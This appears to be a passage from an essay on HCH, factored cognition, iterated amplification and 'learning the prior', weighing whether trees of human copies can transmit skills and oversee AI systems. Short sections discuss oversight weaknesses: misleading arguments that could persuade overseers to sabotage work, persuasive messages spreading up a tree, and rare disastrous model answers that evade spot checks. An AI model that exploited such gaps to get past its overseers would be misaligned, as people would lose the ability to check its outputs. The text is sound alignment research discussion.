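The method works only if the questions get easier. If Hugh always passed his question on unchanged and repeated the reply, no copy would do any work. Both "yes" and "no" would also satisfy the definition, because the machine has to answer as Hugh would, and Hugh would repeat whatever it told him. Ought's remedy is to limit the total number of calls. Each node has a budget and gives part of it to every copy it consults.

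Hugh could try to prove a theorem in the same way. He decides that lemmas A, B and C would be enough, and gives each to a copy, which may ask for further lemmas. The copies working on A and B cannot talk to each other, so the tree might prove the same small result thousands of times. A trick that one copy discovers while working on A will help with B only if the copy mentions it in its answer and Hugh then thinks to include it in another question.

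Messages can also contain pointers, which are labels that stand for longer pieces of text. A node can open a pointer to read the text, or pass the pointer on unopened. Together, the nodes can then sort a list of a million items or work through a whole book without any one of them reading all of it.

HCH does not specify how long each copy has. *Epistemology of HCH* traces the idea to an earlier proposal by Christiano, in which the person spends a few days on a question and can program, run experiments and talk to people. Ought gives each worker 15 minutes. A person can learn a good deal about a new subject in a few days, but in 15 minutes they have to rely almost entirely on what they already know.

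### Follow-up questions to the same copy

In the basic version, which researchers now call weak HCH, each copy answers one question and then no longer exists. Like the failed go-betweens in the laser study, copies near the top of the tree have not done the work themselves. They combine answers from other copies and cannot ask those copies what they meant.

Strong HCH allows longer exchanges. When a copy replies, the node that asked also receives a pointer to that copy as it was at that moment, with its memory of the exchange. The node can then send the copy another message, return to an earlier pointer and ask something different, or include the pointer in a message to a third node.

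Strong HCH would remove much of the limit that text messages impose. Suppose one copy has just spent its time getting used to an unfamiliar kind of equation. In weak HCH, it has to write down whatever might help the others, but in strong HCH another node can consult that copy directly, which is more like borrowing a staff member from another laboratory than reading its paper.

However, nobody can save a person's state of mind and restart it whenever a message arrives. Ought proposes giving each follow-up to a different worker, who reads the record of the exchange so far. This worker lacks whatever the previous one learned but didn't write down, so the same limit applies again. Software can resume a language model's conversation from any saved point, which is much closer to the ideal.

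Follow-ups could also defeat the purpose of the scheme. If each one gave the copy another 15 minutes, a long enough exchange would let it study for months. Ought similarly objects to stopping a worker's clock while the worker waits for answers, because this gives one person more time to think.

### What copying does for Collins's five kinds

A laser builder in 1971 lacked skills that the paper's writer had. In HCH, the reader has all the skills the writer had before the task, and they differ only in what they have seen since. The table covers these two cases separately for each of Collins's kinds of knowledge.

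| Kind | Learned before the task | Learned by one node during the task |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | Copying removes the problem | Copying mostly removes it. Copies have no rivals to guard against, but a short message still lacks room for everything |
| Mismatched salience | Removes it, because writer and reader take the same things for granted | Reduces it. The writer knows how the reader thinks, but may forget what the reader has not seen |
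| Ostensive | Removes it, because every copy has seen and felt the same things | Leaves it, because text cannot show a new sight or feel |
| Unrecognized | Removes it, because every copy has the habit whether or not anyone knows that it matters | Leaves it, because a node cannot report what it has not noticed |
| Uncognized | Removes it, because every copy already speaks the language | Leaves it, because nobody absorbs such an ability from a message |

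Copying removes only the difficulty of passing knowledge on, and does nothing about gaps and errors that all the copies share.

Mismatched salience is probably the most important row for problems that people solve by thinking, since these rarely involve a new feel or sight. Shared training helped Ioffe learn Feynman diagrams, but Welton needed repeated coaching despite it. Copies of one person are far more alike than any two physicists. Even so, before Ought's programming relay began, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah predicted that a copy of himself who knew the answer to a hard problem would find it difficult to explain to a copy who didn't. Nobody can run that experiment on people, but someone could run it with a language model by giving one instance a problem to work on, letting it write a note of limited length, and measuring how much the note helped a fresh instance of the same model.

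### Skills that need the whole problem in view

A copy can use an inherited skill only if it sees enough of the problem. Christiano discusses this in *Universality and security amplification*, but he also gives a reason to keep messages short. Some message, such as a clever but misleading argument, might persuade Hugh to sabotage the work. Asking ten copies would not help, because the same argument would persuade all ten. If each node could receive only simple messages, researchers could test a large sample of them in advance. Christiano felt fairly safe with about 10⁸ possible messages and unsafe with 10³⁰.

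In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders, another AI safety researcher, converts these figures to between about 10 and 38 words of ordinary English. He calls a person who works under such a limit a low-bandwidth overseer, and points out that a table listing the person's response to every possible message could replace the person.

Such a limit would weaken skills like translation. A bilingual person can translate a sentence by reading it, but may have no access to this ability except by using it on whole sentences. If each copy sees only a few words, the translation will get worse. Christiano writes that after enough subdivision, the tree may contain no knowledge of French and merely recommend a dictionary. He accepts this loss, but hopes the tree can still reason well enough to use outside expertise, for example by hiring a translator and working out how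 far to trust the result.

Christiano offers limited evidence that a tree could recover part of what it loses. It comes from three rounds of a game he played with people sympathetic to the idea. Two debaters described a picture to a judge who could not see it. A debater might claim that the picture showed a cat, support this by saying the ears were pointed, support that by saying two lines met at 60 degrees, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge could check. Christiano thought an honest debater could win quite easily. But the debaters knew what the picture showed because they had seen all of it. A tree would have to work from the pixels up to the cat, which he thinks it could do by following the same steps in reverse.

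Long messages let a node use more of its skill but are harder to make safe, while short messages are easier to test but lose skills that the copies had in common. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained more broadly in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that Christiano's answers to one difficulty tended to make others worse. He could not see "any concrete setup and consistent simultaneous setting of the variables" that made the whole scheme work. Message length seems to be a fair example of this problem, although an intermediate length might still work.

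### New skills in ten-minute pieces

With a more generous limit, a node's time becomes the main constraint. Someone who reads 250 words a minute can read at most 2,500 words in ten minutes. Suppose a problem requires a textbook of 180,000 words. If each node reads for nine minutes and spends the last minute writing a 25-word note, 80 nodes can cover the book. The node above them can read their 2,000 words in eight minutes, which leaves two minutes for the problem itself. Each note is one-ninetieth as long as the passage it replaces, and its writer had to decide what to keep without having read the rest of the book.

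In a sensible tree, the person at the top would start from the problem, work out which definitions and methods it needed, and have copies find them, rather than have them summarize everything. This should work well for facts. Saunders asks whether it would also work for understanding, so that a person could solve an exercise from a mathematics textbook in 15 minutes by delegating to people who don't know the subject either and have only 15 minutes each with the book.

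An HCH tree cannot directly replace practice by dividing it among copies. A skill that takes 300 hours to learn would fill 1,800 ten-minute turns, which is a tiny number for the tree. But if 1,800 copies each practise for ten minutes, all of them are still beginners. The tree has to solve the problem without any copy having the skill.

Some tasks, such as multiplication, are easy to break into written steps. Ought points out that nodes with pointers could imitate a universal Turing machine, a simple theoretical device that can carry out any computation. Each node would perform one step and need not understand the rest. So in principle a tree can follow any procedure that a computer can, however little its members know. But somebody has to supply the procedure, and if experts have never managed to write down how they do something, the tree's members must work it out themselves.

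An HCH tree could also search. If a proof takes five steps, with 20 possible moves at each, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, sequences to try. An expert who can see that only two moves are promising at each step has 32. A tree with millions of nodes could try all 3.2 million, so it could manage without the expert's eye for a good move. For a proof of ten steps, it would need to try about 10 trillion sequences, while the expert would have only 1,024. These numbers are invented, but they show why a tree can do without a skill on short problems and still need it on long ones.

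Christiano has considered a more generous tree with ten levels, in which each person has a day and can ask ten questions, for a total of about 1.1 billion days of work, or 3 million years. His rough guess was that the people in it might start without knowing any calculus and arrive at general relativity, at least if messages could contain pointers. His questioner replied that a day isn't long enough to become fluent even in calculus. Christiano said that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. Copies could look up each rule and apply it without being fluent, but someone would have to recognize a promising physical idea after at most a day with the subject.

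### Finding and checking Ramanujan's results

Christiano asks a great deal of HCH because he wants people to be able to supervise AI systems with it. If an AI had worked out something that the tree could not understand, it might propose a plan with consequences that the tree would miss. In *Towards formalizing universality* he therefore tries to define what it means for a tree to know at least as much as some simpler program. The definition takes the viewpoint of an observer who can compare the two:

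E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

E is the observer's expectation, E₁ is the tree's, and E₂ is the program's. X is any quantity, and Φ is any suitably simple fact about E₁ and E₂. Suppose the observer learns that the tree's estimate of the chance of rain is 70% and the program's is 90%. If the equation holds, the observer will go with 70%, because the tree's estimate already reflects any useful information the program had.

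In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu doubts that a tree could do this for a program that reasoned like Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician who recorded nearly 3,900 results and often could not explain how he had found them. Zhu quotes a story about a puzzle Ramanujan solved. The houses on a street are numbered from 1 to n, and the numbers below x add up to the same total as the numbers above it. The puzzle asks for n and x, where n is between 50 and 500. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction, a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction and so on, which gave every solution for streets of any length. He said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, and that when he asked himself which one, it came to him.

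Anyone can check the answer, which is n = 288 and x = 204. The numbers from 1 to 203 add up to 20,706, and so do the numbers from 205 to 288. A tree could also find it by brute force, since there are only 451 possible values of n.

The general solution takes more insight, but mathematicians can now explain it. The condition on the two totals simplifies to

x² = n(n + 1)/2, or (2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1

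So the fraction (2n + 1)/(2x) must be extremely close to √2. The continued fraction for √2 gives the approximations 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on. Every second one, starting with the first, solves the puzzle. The fraction 577/408 gives n = 288 and x = 204.

A student can learn this method from a page of text. But the page contains only what Ramanujan found, and it would not help the student find the next result the way Ramanujan did. Zhu thinks verbal breakdowns of reasoning are good enough for checking Ramanujan's results, since mathematicians have verified most of them. He sees no reason to expect that such breakdowns could reproduce the intuition that produced the results, and he knows of no mathematician since Ramanujan who has reasoned in his style.

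That last observation is weaker than it sounds, because mathematicians of Ramanujan's ability are very rare and none has had millions of assistants. A tree might also reach many of the same results by a slower route. Still, no one is known to have acquired his intuition from a written account, although people have studied his notebooks for decades.

Wei Dai, who has written many detailed criticisms of Christiano's proposals, thought the tree would have to reverse-engineer the program, understand why it worked, and then reason in the same way. This seemed possible to him, but he thought it might take a lot of computation. Christiano was aiming for results in which the tree needs only a fixed multiple of the program's computation. If the multiple is 10, a program that takes a million steps requires 10 million from the tree. If the tree's steps grow with the square of the program's steps instead,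 the same program requires a trillion. Dai thought the tree's steps could easily grow faster than in proportion to the program's, and perhaps faster than any fixed power, because the tree might need a new theory to explain how the program chose which proofs to try.

Another commenter suggested that a tree could screen only for danger and reject anything it could not understand within its budget. This would take less work, but it would also throw away the insights that made a Ramanujan-like program worth having.

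### Following reasoning that people did not invent

Christiano's reasons for optimism are about programs that already exist and have a good record. *Towards formalizing universality* works through several ways such a program might reason.

The simplest is deduction from general rules. A program might predict poker hands partly from the rule that Bob's eyes tend to twitch when he is lying. The tree can test the rule on past hands and judge how reliable it is. Suppose the rule was right in 18 of 20 hands, and that a sound rule would be right 90% of the time and a worthless one half the time. That record is about 1,570 times as likely if the rule is sound than if it is worthless, so someone who had given the rule one chance in 1,000 of being sound should now give it about 61%. Once the tree accepts the rule, it can draw the same conclusions as the program, and no node needs experience reading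 Bob's face because the rule is already in words.

Other programs might predict by simulating a physical situation. The tree can test the simulation against past data in the same way, but it must also work out what the parts of the simulation represent. If a program models every atom in a room, the tree must find out which atoms make up Alice before it can learn anything about her. Christiano suggests searching for translations between the atoms and ordinary descriptions, and keeping the one that best explains what people already know about the room.

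Alien reasoning is a harder case. Christiano imagines a program that fills in a large table of numbers according to mathematical constraints and reads its prediction from one corner. People could see that the predictions were good without knowing what the other numbers meant. He hopes that a careful reasoner could find an interpretation that explains both the constraints and the program's success, but calls this discussion "pretty speculative". He is less worried about a program that designs a better program, because the people in the tree can ask why the first program predicted that the second would work. He remains much more worried about opaque computations that "just work".

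Ramanujan's intuition seems to belong with these. A tree could learn to trust the intuition from its track record, as his colleagues did, and take a new formula seriously before anyone had proved it. But someone must already have the intuition. Christiano's argument is about keeping up with a clever program that people have built, and it gives little reason to think that copies of an ordinary mathematician could produce Ramanujan's results on their own.

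### Training the person before making the copies

So far the person in the tree has had no special preparation. Saunders argues that it is misleading to think of HCH as strangers hired online who each read a question, think briefly and do their best. In one alternative he describes, a team of safety researchers writes down how to split each of 100 million possible questions, and a computer follows the list. In another, the team writes a manual on how to break down questions, and a worker called Bob studies it carefully. The team tests many people like Bob and monitors how they apply the manual.

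Saunders was mainly concerned with safety. He would find it hard to trust a tree of well-meaning strangers as it grew, because it might accidentally hand control to an unsafe process. But his point also applies to skill. Bob can study and practise with teachers for years before anyone copies him, and every copy will have what he learned. Saunders compares him to a translator, who can learn to translate any ten-word English sentence into German even though nobody could list all the translations. This answers much of the worry about ten-minute nodes when somebody already has the skill and can teach it, but not when the problem requires a skill that nobody yet has.

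Dai replied that the list of questions, and the manual too if Bob merely follows it, would require researchers to notice and solve all the critical problems of reasoning in advance, which HCH was supposed to avoid. Saunders partly agreed, but thought a person could still correct small mistakes that would make a list fail, such as a typing error in a question.

### Do the problems of organizations carry over?

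In 2022 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, also argued against HCH from the experience of ordinary organizations. He called it an infinite bureaucracy and predicted that it would fail as bureaucracies do. He thought that most people in real bureaucracies are decent and trying to help, so he attributed the failures to a shortage of good coordination and of people who can explain one specialist's needs to another. For example, a business owner and a lawyer who both want a good contract will usually write a worse one together than a business owner who knows the law would write alone. Wentworth also cited Ought's relay as confirmation.

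An engineer on a design team wrote in the same discussion that ten people can design a better device than any one of them, but only because they constantly explain things to each other until their understanding overlaps. A problem with a laser may be easiest to solve by changing the software, and only someone who knows both will see that. He said the project would collapse if 100 people each spent a tenth of the time on it instead.

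Wentworth also worried that messages could spread because they were persuasive, whether or not they were true. A node might ignore its question and argue instead that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is persuasive, the node above passes it on. In Christiano's tree of 1.1 billion people, a reply that occurred once in a million answers would occur about 1,100 times. Even though nobody meant any harm, the most persuasive of these replies would have the best chance of reaching the top.

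Dai objected that Wentworth relied too much on organizations whose members have different interests. Economists attribute many inefficiencies in firms and markets to such differences, and Dai argued that most of these inefficiencies would disappear if everyone in the economists' models wanted the same thing. Copies of one person have no reason to claim credit for each other's work. Their labour is also free in theory, so a tree can use as much of it for coordination as it likes. Dai was sceptical of HCH for other reasons, but he wanted Wentworth to explain why shared goals and unlimited free labour would still not be enough.

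Wentworth answered that the difficulty is partly about information. People can learn from a price, for example, how costly something is to others, and they would need to know this even if they all had the same aim. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who were broadly on the same side, and they still had a lot of trouble coordinating. Another participant said that the residents of his shared house trusted each other, but early in the pandemic they spent hours every week negotiating rules about risk. Most of the negotiating stopped after they agreed on a charge for each unit of infection risk. Dai accepted that finding out such things takes labor, but doubted that this matters when labor is free.

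Both seem to be right about part of the problem. Copying removes the rivalry that kept laser builders from helping one another, and free labour allows any amount of explanation. But neither lets a node know which fact another node lacks. Free labour would not have shown the breast-cancer laboratories that they needed to compare how they stirred their tissue, although with enough of it they could have compared everything. Copies also have an advantage that start-ups and households lack. As Shah pointed out, the person can work out once how to divide problems and write messages well, and every copy will know it. Wentworth accepted this argument, but thought that if so much depended on it, researchers should be testing it on people.

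### Training a model on the tree's answers

One way around the text limit is to teach by example. Christiano's practical proposal, iterated distillation and amplification, repeats two steps. A person first answers questions with the help of many copies of an AI model (amplification). Developers then train a new model to give the same answers directly (distillation), and the person consults the new model in the next round.

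The model learns from many questions and answers, not from an explanation. If a tree chooses chess moves by slow analysis, a model trained to predict its choices may learn to recognize good moves at sight, a skill that no node had or wrote down. Every node can consult the model in the next round, so each can start from what the tree worked out in the round before. This is probably the best answer to the problem of practice, since months of experience can accumulate in the model even though no person in the tree works for more than a few minutes.

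Distillation trains a model to imitate the tree's answers, so the tree must first be able to produce good ones. If a tree cannot find results like Ramanujan's, a model that copies it faithfully will not find them either. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* also stresses that Christiano's aim is modest. He wants an agent as capable as some known machine learning method that has not been made safe, and does not claim that it could solve every problem a human can.

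After distillation, people can no longer read the reasoning. In a tree of people, an inspector could trace a wrong answer back to the message that caused it, but a distilled model answers in one step, and its skill is stored in millions or billions of numbers. Developers can compare its answers with the tree's, but this can miss rare failures. If a model gives a disastrous answer to one in every 100,000 questions, developers who check 10,000 answers have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If people then ask the model 100,000 questions, there is about a 63% chance of at least one disastrous answer.

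### Putting what data teach into readable text

The second way around the limit still uses text, but tries to put into it what a machine can learn from data. Christiano called this "learning the prior" in 2020. Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, explains it more simply in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*.

Her example is a program that learns to recognize breeds of dog from labelled photographs in which every husky stands on snow. An ordinary model might learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that white pixels at the bottom of the picture mean "husky". Both rules fit the labelled photographs, but the second fails on a photograph of a husky on grass. A person would know which rule was more sensible, but may not know the breeds.

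Barnes's method looks for a set of written instructions, Z, that a person would find plausible and that also fits the data. It chooses the Z with the highest value of

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

Prior(Z) is how plausible a person finds the instructions Z before seeing the data. P(y | x, Z) is how likely the person thinks label y is for photograph x if the instructions are true. The sum covers all the labelled photographs. In an invented example, both rules score −10 for fitting the photographs, but plausibility adds −5 for the rule about the wolf-like dog and −12 for the rule about white pixels. The totals are −15 and −22, so the more sensible rule, about the dog, scores higher. A model can learn to predict the person's judgments, so nobody has to read every version of Z.

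People then use the selected instructions to label some of the new photographs, and a model learns from those labels to label the rest. The model still has to imitate people, but it trains on the same kind of photograph it will be used on. GPT-4o did something similar but cruder when it drew guidance from expert tutors' records, although nobody searched for the guidance that best predicted the experts' replies.

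Unlike distillation, the method produces instructions that people can inspect, so a reader could object if they mentioned snow. But anything the words fail to convey is lost. Barnes thinks that explaining how to recognize a dog breed is probably much harder than showing someone examples, and that people who look for features on a list may do worse than people who have learned to recognize dogs at sight. A diagram would help with dogs, but it is less clear what would help a person follow instructions about how proteins fold. Christiano similarly conceded that in his first version, in which one person reads a few pages, that person's predictions would not be as good as those of someone who had spent years practising on the data.

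He proposed making Z far longer, perhaps the size of a library, and using a tree of workers or a debate between models to find the relevant passages. If even a library were too small, another model could generate each part of Z on request. People could then check any passage but never all of Z, so they would again depend on a model to identify what mattered.

Barnes also considers replacing most of the text with a neural network and notes on what its parts do. One note might be that a particular unit responds to dogs' ears. A blind person could use such a network to sort photographs by breed, which would be nearly impossible with written instructions for examining each pixel. The network would do the recognizing that nobody can put into words, and the person would judge whether the pieces fitted together sensibly. But the notes could be wrong. If snow appeared in every labelled photograph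 of a husky and in no others, a unit that detects snow would look like a husky detector. A careful reader might notice that the unit fired without any sign of ears or fur, and reject the note. Barnes does not settle whether any notes could let a person use, or even check, everything a network has learned.
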